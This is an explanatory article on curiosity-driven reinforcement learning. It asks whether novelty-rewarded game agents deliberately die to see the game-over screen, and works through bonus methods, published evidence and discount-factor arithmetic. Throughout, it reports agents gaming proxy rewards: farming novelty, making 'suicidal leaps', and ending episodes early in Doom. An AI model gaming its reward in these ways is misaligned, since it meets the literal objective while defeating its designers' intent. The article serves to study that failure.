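# Curious agents and the game-over screen: when a reward for novelty pays an agent to end its own episode

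## How can an agent be rewarded for novelty?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from the task, as a game's score does. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built programs that give themselves an extra reward whenever they encounter something new, to encourage them to explore. Such a program can collect reward from things that are new but worthless. The standard example is a video-game player that dies to see the game-over screen, and one press report describes agents doing this on purpose. Whether dying earns the program more reward depends on how the designer computes the novelty reward and how much of the future the program takes into account.

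### The basic terms, in one small game

In a simple platform game, a figure starts at the left edge of a level, and the player has four buttons: left, right, jump and wait. To the right are a pit, then a ladder up to a ledge with a key on it, and a locked door at the far end. The player scores one point for opening the door and nothing for anything else. If the figure falls into the pit, a game-over screen appears and the figure goes back to the left edge.

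The program that presses the buttons is the *agent*, and the game is its *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen), takes an action, and gets a *reward*, which is 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent gets.

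More reward over what period, though? The usual answer, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out along with the rest of this vocabulary, is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 15 steps from now is worth $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, and a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37. One can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that play continues for another step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ play would last about 100 steps on average.

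Because the return is not known in advance, the agent learns a *value estimate* $V(s)$ of the return it will get from state $s$ onwards. It could correct this estimate by playing to the end and adding up the rewards. Most methods instead use *bootstrapping*, which replaces the rewards not yet received with the agent's own estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate is 0.30 at the foot of the ladder and 0.50 one rung up. When the figure climbs that rung, it earns nothing, so the target for the foot of the ladder is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.50 = 0.495$, and training moves the 0.30 part of the way towards it. Over many such updates, the value of the point at the door spreads back along the route to the left edge.

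An *episode* is one run of the game, from the start to an end such as the pit or a time limit, and the return to the start afterwards is the *reset*. The game software marks the end with a flag, usually named "done", and the standard update uses that flag to switch bootstrapping off:

$$\text{target} = r + (1 - \text{done})\,\gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. When the figure falls into the pit, done equals 1 and the target is just $r$. Everything after the game-over screen then counts as zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same convention as entering a state that leads only back to itself and never pays anything. A return that stops there is an *episodic return*. A designer can also ignore the flag and bootstrap straight through the reset, so that the target for falling into the pit includes the discounted value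 of being back at the left edge. That gives a *non-episodic return*.

### Why add a second reward

An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. Suppose the door is 20 presses away and only one of the four buttons is right each time. The agent will reach the door about once in a trillion attempts. Until it does, every reward is 0, so training has no way to improve it. Researchers call a reward like this *sparse*.

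Rewards can be just as sparse in real test environments. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a 3D maze where the agent gets a single point for finding a vest. Even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room. The notorious case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game full of traps. When Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, most published agents averaged scores close to zero and had failed to explore most of the 24 rooms on the first level.

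One could scatter extra points along the route by hand. That takes work for every new game, and it can backfire: in Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns points for touching the ball may learn to touch it again and again and forget about winning. The alternative is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself from novelty, surprise or learning, and which needs no knowledge of where the door is. The score is then the *extrinsic reward*, and the agent trains on a weighted sum of the two:

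$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts relative to score. Experimenters who want to study curiosity alone drop the extrinsic term. Those who care about the score may shrink $\beta$ during training, because a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy away from the best one, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

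### Three ways to compute the bonus

**Counting visits.** *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the first exploration bonus to Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ algorithm of 1991. The most common form today is

$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, this visit included. The agent earns 1 the first time it stands on the ledge, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The left edge, after 10,000 visits, pays 0.01.

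The uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a bonus that shrinks at the same rate tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. Some algorithms use $1/n$, which shrinks faster, but Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that small can guarantee near-optimal play.

Plain counting fails on real video games because the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Bellemare and colleagues instead use a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns a probability to every screen, then measure how much a screen's probability rises after the model trains on that screen once more. If it rises from 1/100 to 2/101, the pseudo-count is 1, because a screen seen once in 100 observations would show the same rise. A rise from 50/100 to 51/101 gives a pseudo-count of 50. Training on one screen also raises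 the probability of similar screens, so a screen can have a positive pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact screen. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

**Forward-model error.** The second approach pays for *prediction error*, the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent then observed. The version by Pathak and colleagues has three parts that train together. An encoder turns each screen into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive screens and guesses which button the agent pressed in between. This second task is there to shape the features: it favours whatever the buttons affect, and clouds drifting across the background are no help with it. Finally, a forward model takes the current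 features and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. Its error is the reward:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

with $\eta$ a scaling constant. For an example, pretend that the features are just the figure's horizontal position and its height (learned features are rarely so tidy) and set $\eta = 1$. The agent presses right at the edge of the pit for the first time. Going by experience on flat ground, the model predicts (5, 0). The figure drops, and the observed features are (5, −2). The squared distance is 4 and the reward is 2. Some falls later the model predicts (5, −1.8), and the same event pays 0.02.

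An agent trained only on this reward, with no points from the game, crossed a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then ran the same kind of agent in 54 environments. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in all of them. Surprisingly, the features from an untrained network with random weights were often good enough.

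**Random network distillation (RND).** Several of the same researchers then made a random network the whole of the prediction problem. In the method of Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a target network $f$ gets random weights at the start and never changes. It turns any screen $x$ into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the copying error:

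$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the target network's output for the opening screen is (0.30, −0.70). After thousands of visits, the predictor's output is (0.31, −0.69), so the bonus is 0.0002. For the game-over screen, the target output is (−0.5, 0.9), but the predictor has never trained on that screen and outputs (0.2, 0.4). The bonus is $0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74$. Only the relative sizes of the bonuses matter, because the method divides them by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary.

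This method could fail because a good enough predictor might copy the target on every input, including screens the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as it should for a novelty detector. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained only on the RND bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms.

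The two prediction-based bonuses measure different things. A forward model's error is large when a change is hard to predict, even if the agent has seen the resulting screen many times. RND's error depends on how familiar the screen is, regardless of how the agent reached it.

Prediction error has a reducible (epistemic) part, which more data would remove, and an irreducible (aleatoric) part, which comes from true randomness. The error on a ladder the agent has climbed only once is reducible, while the error in guessing a coin toss is irreducible. Only the reducible part is a sign of novelty. A forward model's error includes both parts, so a television showing static (the "noisy TV") can keep a curious agent watching. For this reason, some researchers reward *learning progress*, the fall in error through training, rather than the error itself. RND avoids the randomness in another way, since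 its target network always gives the same output for the same screen.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compares several of these bonuses using the same learning algorithm and the same 200 million frames of play. The bonuses helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In five of six hard-exploration games, they did about as well as an old, crude rule: take the best-known action most of the time and a random one now and then. In easier games, they typically lowered the score. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), similarly concludes that the bonuses bring large gains where rewards are sparse and delayed but may do harm elsewhere.

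Work on curiosity has continued, partly with the aim of building world models (learned simulators of the environment). *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how good a world model each one helps to build. Curiosity rewards were the strongest overall, and plain prediction error was among the best in a Minecraft-like survival game.

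### What novelty stands in for

Designers use novelty bonuses to get the agent to find out things it can use, such as where a ladder leads or what a key opens. Nobody can measure how useful a piece of information is before the agent has it, so designers reward novelty as a proxy.

Agents can game proxy rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines such gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and add that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole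 that a weaker one would miss.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that maximising a novelty bonus can lead an agent to choose the less informative option. In its example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring some day, and the agent makes one permanent choice at startup. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, or it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is strictly more informative, because an agent that knows the rule can simulate the display. Yet under the paper's count bonus, every reward-maximising policy skips inspection in any run of 64 steps or more. A reward for surprise leads to the same choice at every discount factor below 1. More training would not help, because these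 policies are already optimal for those rewards. The example was constructed to show this failure, and it includes no deaths or resets.

The game-over screen can produce a large novelty bonus early in training, when the agent has mostly shuffled around the left edge and has hardly ever fallen into the pit. A count bonus gives 0.05 for a stretch of floor the agent has visited 400 times and 1 for its first game-over screen. The forward model has trained only on figures that keep walking, so its error at the pit is large. RND's error is also large, because the screen is full of unfamiliar text. When Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, some of the spikes came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped danger or picked up an object.

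But the game-over screen leads only back to the left edge, the most familiar place in the game, and not to a ladder or key. All three bonuses still reward the agent for reaching the screen, at least until it becomes familiar too. The question is whether that reward can ever be large enough to make falling into the pit a better choice than jumping over it.

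## Did curious agents really die to see the game-over screen?

The claim comes from an August 2018 article on the business news site Quartz. The article covered *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a new study of curious agents by researchers at OpenAI (an AI laboratory), the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Edinburgh. Quartz wrote that because the agent earned reward for seeing new things, it would sometimes "die on purpose just to see the Game Over screen". The study contains no such finding, and in it Burda and colleagues write that their agents avoided dying.

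Quartz does not name the game, say how often the deaths happened or quote anyone about them. It spoke to one of the study's authors, Harri Edwards, but the only remarks it attributes to Edwards are about a different experiment, in which the researchers put a television in a maze. The anecdote may have come from the same conversation, or it may be a reporter's guess at what a reward for novelty would produce.

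Other sites covered the story without mentioning deliberate deaths. The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018), dated 23 August, credits Quartz but quotes a passage from the study that describes the agent trying to stay alive. Next Nature (2018) ran matching text in October. Readers could therefore get opposite ideas of the experiment depending on which site they read.

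### What the researchers ran and what they saw

Burda and colleagues used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which the agent controls both paddles, two simulated-robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The forward model's prediction error was the only reward, and the researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents. They also withheld the "done" flag, which made the return non-episodic and meant that the agent could detect a death only as a change in the picture.

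The agents often played well anyway. With inverse-dynamics features, which are learned by guessing which button the agent pressed, the curious agent collected more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. With features from an untrained random network, the figure was 70%. A caption in the appendix gives slightly lower figures, about 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. In *Super Mario Bros.*, after the researchers raised the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

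Burda and colleagues write that without the flag, dying is "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". They report that in practice the agent does avoid it, because death leads back to the beginning of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. Their example is *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As the ball hits more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the familiar full wall comes back, so the agent has to keep the ball in play to keep seeing new patterns.

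This observation comes from the people who ran the agents, so it deserves more weight than an unsourced sentence in a news report, but it is still informal. Burda and colleagues did not publish a count of deaths or compare the agent's death rate with that of random play. Their closest evidence is a plot of average episode length in eight Atari games and Mario, which they discuss only for *Pong*, where episodes grew longer while the score levelled off. They also did not test their explanation, for instance by making the start of a game unfamiliar and checking whether the agent died more often.

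The scores offer some indirect evidence that the agents did not regularly die on purpose, since an agent that did would have trouble getting through 11 levels of Mario. But good scores are compatible with an occasional deliberate death, or with a phase of them early in training while the game-over screen was new. In at least a quarter of the Atari games, the curious agent did not beat random play, and in some it seemed to drive the score down. Burda and colleagues suggest that some of these games' scores have little to do with exploration and that in others the agent explored inefficiently. They do not suggest that agents were dying to see the game-over screen.

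Both accounts could be true if "sometimes" in the Quartz article refers to isolated incidents in particular games. If so, the researchers left them out of their other public accounts as well. The project page by Burda and colleagues has gameplay videos from all 54 environments, but its text does not mention deliberate death. A video could show an agent dying, but not whether it would have died without a reward for the screen that followed.

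A later post by OpenAI, which Edwards co-wrote, describes how curious agents behave. In *Breakout*, the intrinsic reward spiked when the agent saw a new arrangement of bricks early in training, and again when it first cleared the level. In *Pong*, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it, even against the game's built-in opponent. The post also reports failures, including agents that got stuck in front of the television. It doesn't mention an agent killing itself to look at a screen, although it would have been the natural place to do so if the researchers had seen that happen.

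### Death does surprise the agent

Still, the Quartz story is plausible, because the moment of death can produce a large novelty reward. In 2019, Burge published a smaller replication of the Mario experiments, with 8 copies of the game in parallel and at most 350 hours of play per level. The agents passed 8 of the 14 levels listed. Burge ranks changes on the screen by size, since larger changes are harder to predict. A moving character is a small change, and a scrolling background is a larger one. The largest are a change of level and the black screen that appears when Mario dies. Dying therefore produces a prediction error about as large as entering a new level does, and restarting the level produces another large error.

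Burge reasons that an agent rewarded only for the surprise of the next moment would choose avoidable deaths. The agents in the replication instead maximised a discounted sum of present and future surprises. Death still gives them large prediction errors, but it returns Mario to the same level, where the errors that follow are close to zero, so moving right yields more reward overall.

The error at the restart adds to Burda and colleagues' explanation. The start of the game is familiar, as they say, but the cut to it from a black screen can itself be surprising, at least until the forward model has learned to predict it.

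Burge publishes no error values for these moments and no death rates, so this is mostly an argument about how the reward works. The deaths Burge does describe look like ordinary failures. In one castle level, the boss, Bowser, often killed the agent because of an obstacle, and in level 8-1 the agent could not make a very long jump. When training went badly, the agent sometimes stood still or got stuck against a wall, but more training usually fixed that.

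Burda and colleagues recorded the RND bonus during an episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and their plot shows spikes when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Of the moments they numbered, four involve losing a life and eight are escapes. The agent passed through 17 rooms in that episode and picked up a torch for the first time, which caused the large spike at the end. The smaller spikes came from fairly rare events that the agent had already experienced several times.

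The plot measures reward, and it shows that the agent could still get a bonus for losing a life after doing so repeatedly. We can't tell from it whether the agent lost those lives deliberately. It also covers only one episode, which the researchers chose because of the torch. And losing a life sets the agent back much less than a game over. After at least three of the four losses, the agent played on, so it could collect the bonus without starting the game again.

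The RND agent also spent a lot of time near danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They call this "dancing with skulls", and they saw similar behaviour in another Atari game, *Pitfall!*. They suggest this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has seen fewer of them than safe ones.

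The agent has to survive one jump over the skull to make the next, so this behaviour is at least as consistent with a reward for near misses as with an agent trying to die. Burda and colleagues base their description on watching the agent and do not report how many of these dances ended in death.

The closest parallel to a game-over screen comes from Atari's *Bowling*. According to the OpenAI post, a curious agent learned to play the game better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. After a strike, the scoreboard flashes in a way that is hard to predict. The researchers think this attracted the agent, but they do not report testing the explanation by hiding the scoreboard and training the agent again. The game-over story needs the same mechanism, except that the display follows death instead of good play.

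In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues discuss deliberate game overs as a hypothetical in which the agent is motivated by points. If the agent's return from the game score continued through the reset, it could collect a reward near the start, get a game over on purpose and repeat this forever. When the reward is for novelty, they expect a game over to be a deterrent. They imagine a player called Alice who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she gets a game over, she has to spend time replaying the beginning, which is no longer very interesting.

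### Has anyone measured it?

An agent dies "on purpose" here if training has made the fatal action more likely because of the reward that follows it. One way to test this would be to train two sets of agents in the same way, except that one set gets no novelty reward for the game-over screen. If the other set dies more often, the reward for the screen is the cause. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have made that comparison or otherwise measured how often curious agents die to see the screen.

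The nearest case comes from *SMiRL*, in which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) mainly studied agents rewarded for avoiding surprise. For comparison, they also trained novelty-seeking agents, some with RND and others with the forward-model curiosity of Pathak and colleagues. In one task, a simulated humanoid starts at the edge of a cliff, already moving forward. In another, it stands on a thin pedestal while random forces push it and boxes fly at it. The novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off both, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls", as Berseth and colleagues put it.

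These tasks measured falls, but a humanoid that starts out moving towards a cliff will probably fall unless it learns to brace itself, so a high number of falls would be weak evidence that the agent was seeking them. The jumping is stronger evidence, but we have only the researchers' description of it. There was also no game-over screen to look at. Berseth and colleagues note that falling off the cliff leads to highly irregular and unpredictable body positions, so the fall itself would have supplied the novelty.

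They also counted deaths in a small version of *Tetris*, where an agent dies when the blocks reach the top of the board. The agents that avoided surprise learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths. The novelty-seeking agents built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse over time. The experiment did measure deaths in curious agents, but it does not show that they were seeking the reset, because a board that fills up with varied patterns will reach the top sooner or later anyway.

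The novelty-seeking agents may also just have been playing badly. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy, a measure of variety, of the boards each agent produced. The estimate was 18.6 ± 2.7 for the RND agent and 17.1 ± 1.8 for random play, so the two are hard to tell apart.

The clearest report of agents dying to reach what comes next concerns the surprise-avoiding agents in the same paper. In two tasks based on the shooting game *Doom*, these agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because the next one would begin in a similar state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training to stop this. They mention the problem in an appendix and give no figures. Burda and colleagues say that curious agents avoid death because it leads back to somewhere familiar, which is the same reason the *Doom* agents sought it.

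Many early deaths have a more ordinary cause than curiosity about the game-over screen. In *Cautious Curiosity* (2023), Zhou, Machado and Harteveld trained agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with both a curiosity reward and a game reward. There, an agent with standard forward-model curiosity made about one mistake per run on average, while ordinary human players made 3.67. When the researchers tried their own variant of the agent on three other levels, it did not avoid enemies or obstacles and died at the beginning. They attributed this to a failure to generalise. Someone who had read the Quartz article might have interpreted the same deaths as attempts to reach the game-over screen.

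More recent experiments have come closer to conditions in which an agent might gain reward by dying to see the game-over screen. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained curious agents on Game Boy games and rewarded them for screens that differed from those in a memory of earlier screens. They reset that memory at the start of every episode, so the same screen could count as new in each one. The agents often learned a single route to one high-reward transition. Repeatedly dying to reach the game-over screen would fit this pattern, but the paper's example of such a transition is entering a new map.

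In *Crafter*, a game similar to Minecraft, each new episode takes place in a newly generated world, so death does not return the player to a familiar place. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had adults, children and curious agents play it. They added a game-over screen so that the human players would notice when they had died. One of these players said aloud during the game, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". The agents received a list of labels for nearby objects, along with their health and inventory, rather than the picture on the screen. Lidayan and colleagues compared how well the agents explored but did not report how often they died.

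## When does ending the episode pay more than playing on?

Burda and colleagues expect curious agents to avoid death because it sends them back to parts of the game they already know. This deters an agent only if the novelty reward it loses by replaying those parts is greater than the reward it gets for seeing the game-over screen. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how large the game-over reward must be before dying earns the agent more than playing on.

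### The price of a restart

Suppose the figure in the platform game has crossed the pit and reached a part of the level it hardly knows, where every step earns a novelty reward of $p$. There is a second pit next to it. The designer has chosen a non-episodic return, so rewards after a death count too. If the agent plays on forever, its return is

$$V = p + \gamma p + \gamma^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-\gamma}$$

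If it jumps into the second pit, it earns $D$ for the game-over screen. It then needs $k$ steps to walk back through the familiar part of the level, at a reward of $s$ per step. After that it stands where it stood before, with a return of $V$ ahead of it, but $k+1$ steps later. Quitting therefore pays when

$$D + \gamma s\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{k+1} V > V$$

Moving everything except $D$ to the right and writing $V$ in terms of $p$ gives

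$$D > p + (p-s)\,\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is the reward the agent loses by restarting. The first $p$ is the reward it misses during the step in which it dies. The rest is the difference in reward per step between interesting and familiar ground, $p-s$, summed over the $k$ steps of the walk back, with later steps discounted.

If $D$ stayed the same, an agent that gained by dying once would gain by dying again each time it got back to the same point, because it would face the same choice. Multiplying $D$, $p$ and $s$ by the same number doesn't change whether dying is better than playing on, because that depends on how large the reward from the screen is relative to the reward from play.

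### How many deaths would pay?

The numbers in this example are made up. Let $p = 0.1$, $s = 0.02$ and $k = 100$, so new ground gives five times as much reward as familiar ground and the walk back takes 100 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, those 100 steps count as about 62.8 after discounting, so restarting loses the agent $0.1 + 0.08 \times 62.8 \approx 5.12$ in reward.

Now suppose the agent earns the usual count bonus, scaled up to $10/\sqrt{n}$, for reaching the game-over screen on its $n$th death. The bonus is 10 for the first death, 5.77 for the third and 5 for the fourth. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gains from each of its first three deaths and loses from the fourth death on.

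| Discount factor | Price of a restart | Deaths that pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (looks one step ahead) | 0.10 | 9,999 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 148 |
| 0.99 | 5.12 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 7.71 | 1 |

An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to the walk back after a death, so it keeps dying long after an agent with a higher discount factor has stopped. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues found that agents trained only on the RND bonus explored more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one run reached 21 rooms. This is consistent with the table, but they did not count deaths, and a longer horizon could help exploration in other ways. When the agents also trained on the game score, raising the discount factor for novelty to 0.999 made them perform worse.

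The most important assumption in the example is that $p$ stays fixed, which means the agent never runs out of new ground. The example also assumes that the agent knows all three rewards exactly and always survives the walk back. If it sometimes died on the way, getting back would take longer, and the agent would give up more reward by ending the episode.

The loss from dying also depends on where the pit is. If the first pit were only ten steps from the left edge, an agent that fell in would have just those ten steps to repeat, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss would drop from 5.12 to about 0.36. The novelty reward for the game-over screen would then exceed the loss for 776 deaths instead of 3. Being sent back to a familiar start strongly deters an agent only if it has already got well past that start.

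### Why the screen should lose its pull

A game-over screen that always looks the same is among the easiest things in a game to learn, because a forward model has only one picture to predict and RND's predictor has only one list of numbers to copy.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that in a grid-world experiment, RND's prediction error decayed with repeated visits, much as a count bonus would, when each cell always gave it the same input. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) tracked RND's novelty for short text messages describing events in randomly generated levels. In a task with keys and doors, the novelty of opening a door fell fastest, while putting the key next to a ball stayed novel throughout training. In a harder task, messages such as "it's a wall" quickly lost their novelty, while messages that required killing a minotaur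 kept more of theirs.

A beginner that dies in most episodes sees the game-over screen about as regularly as it bumps into walls, so the screen's novelty should fall just as quickly. This is an inference from other events, though.

Each time the agent dies to see the game-over screen, the next death also becomes less rewarding. For quitting to remain worthwhile, something has to keep $D$ high or reduce what the agent loses by restarting. That loss shrinks if new ground becomes less interesting (lower $p$) or the start becomes more interesting (higher $s$).

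### When the agent forgets what it has seen

Some methods measure novelty only within the current episode, so that an agent does not earn reward by moving back and forth between the same few states. Every death then erases the record of visited states. In the example, each game-over screen would count as the first and earn a reward of 10, which is always more than 5.12. The start of the level would also earn reward as if it were new, so the agent would give up less by ending the episode.

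*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) uses a chain of four states to show how resetting the counts every episode affects the agent's choice at the start. The agent begins in A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth between B and C, while D is a dead end. An agent that remembered earlier episodes would eventually try D. If the counts go back to zero at every reset, the route through B and C always looks more rewarding, and the best policy never visits D.

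Parisi and colleagues instead reset the counts at random moments, on average at most once per horizon, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent then can't trigger a reset by dying, although they chose random resets to stop the first states of every episode from always giving larger rewards.

Adding a task reward might help, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn more reward by playing on than by quitting. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that two widely used per-episode bonuses, E3B and NovelD, lack the mathematical form that would leave the best policy for the task unchanged.

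*Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) reports the most direct observation of this kind of quitting. Its agents earned reward for exploring within a single life, and a "curiosity grid" recorded where they had been. In videos, agents seemed to get trapped in a loop when the grid was reset too often. They made "suicidal leaps" that earned novelty reward on the way down, and losing the life reset the grid, so the same leap would earn reward again.

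This is closer to the Quartz story than anything Burda and colleagues reported, but the evidence is informal and includes no count of the leaps. The agents also seem to have been rewarded for the leap itself, not for a screen after it.

A predictor can forget even if nobody resets it, because neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they train on new data. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured RND's bonus for the opening screen of the Atari game *Jamesbond*. The bonus kept rising during training, even though the screen is identical in every episode.

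They reproduced the effect in a small grid where the agent moved at random. With episodes of 200 steps, the bonus for the starting cell fell, as expected. When the episodes gradually became longer, the bonus rose, because the predictor trained on more and more other cells between visits to the start. Something similar happens in *Jamesbond* as the agent gets better at surviving.

Hwang and colleagues also recorded an episode played by an agent trained on 20 million frames, and looked at the bonus just before each death. A predictor trained on 60 million frames gave these moments a lower bonus than the original predictor had, but by 100 million frames the bonus had gone up again. They suggest that the predictor had forgotten the earlier scene because the agent was by then spending more time in an ocean scene with different enemies. They think a high bonus at these moments misguides the agent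 towards death, but they didn't test whether it made the agent die more often.

Even slight forgetting can reduce an agent's reward. In a task with six connected rooms, Hwang and colleagues gave agents an ordinary count bonus, then shrank the counts slightly at every iteration. Without shrinkage, the agents reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When the counts shrank by 0.1% per iteration, the agents earned almost no reward.

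If the death count in the worked example lost 0.1% at every step, the screen's bonus would rise back above 5.12 about 300 steps after each death, and the agent would keep ending its episodes from time to time. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019), which also found that RND's predictor mainly retains what it learned from recent states, proposes storing old examples and continuing to train on them.

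### When the screen varies or the game gets dull

Many games show something different after each death, such as the final score or the scene in which the player died. If there were 100 equally likely screens and the agent had to get used to each one separately, the example's 3 worthwhile deaths would become roughly 380. The bonus would last much longer but still run out. Only a screen that never stopped producing new pictures would keep its bonus indefinitely, like a noisy TV.

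Nobody seems to have tested this with game-over screens, but there is evidence that agents will seek out changing images that are useless to them. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), an agent with the forward-model curiosity of Pathak and colleagues learned to fire its weapon until it ran out of ammunition. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, where part of the grid produced constantly changing input, RND's visits to the predictable part fell from 22.3% early in training to 1.3% at the end.

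The game-over screen can also remain worth reaching if the rest of the game loses novelty at the same rate. Suppose $p$ and $s$ fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as $D$ does, and slowly enough to be roughly constant over the few hundred steps that matter. The screen would always give 100 times the reward of a step on new ground. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would lose only about 51 times that step's reward by restarting, so ending the episode would still earn more than playing on, however small all the rewards became. This could happen if the agent stopped discovering anything new and played through the same states in every episode.

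Restarting can even increase the agent's reward when the game-over screen itself gives none. If the figure is stuck at the locked door and the agent earns only 0.01 per step there, while the walk from the left edge still earns 0.02, the agent gains about 0.62 by restarting.

Burda and colleagues saw novelty rewards fade in this way in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their agents had no incentive to keep interacting with objects once doing so had become repetitive, so their scores did not stay high. But they do not report that this led agents to restart the game. Parisi and colleagues note that novelty rewards can vanish everywhere if training goes on long enough. Every policy is then equally good, so an agent has no reason either to end the episode or to avoid ending it.

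### When dying loads a new level

The argument that death is boring depends on the game starting again in the same place, but many games generate a new level for every episode. In the example, $s$ then stands for the novelty of the first 100 steps in the new level. If these are as interesting as the part of the game the agent has just left, with $s = p = 0.1$, the reward the agent loses by restarting falls from 5.12 to 0.1. If they are more interesting, say $s = 0.15$, the agent gains about 3.04 by restarting, so it would quit just to get a new level.

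Whether a new level counts as new depends on how the agent measures novelty. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, trained agents to cross a series of rooms with lava walls, where touching a wall ended the episode. One type of agent received a bonus based on how often it had visited each pair of coordinates over its lifetime. Its average reward was 0.99 with a single map, 0.23 with five maps, and 0.00 with an unlimited supply of new maps.

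The bonus failed because a corner the agent had visited on one map counted as familiar on every other map, even though what was there differed from map to map. So new levels counted, if anything, as too familiar, and the agent would not have gained any novelty by dying.

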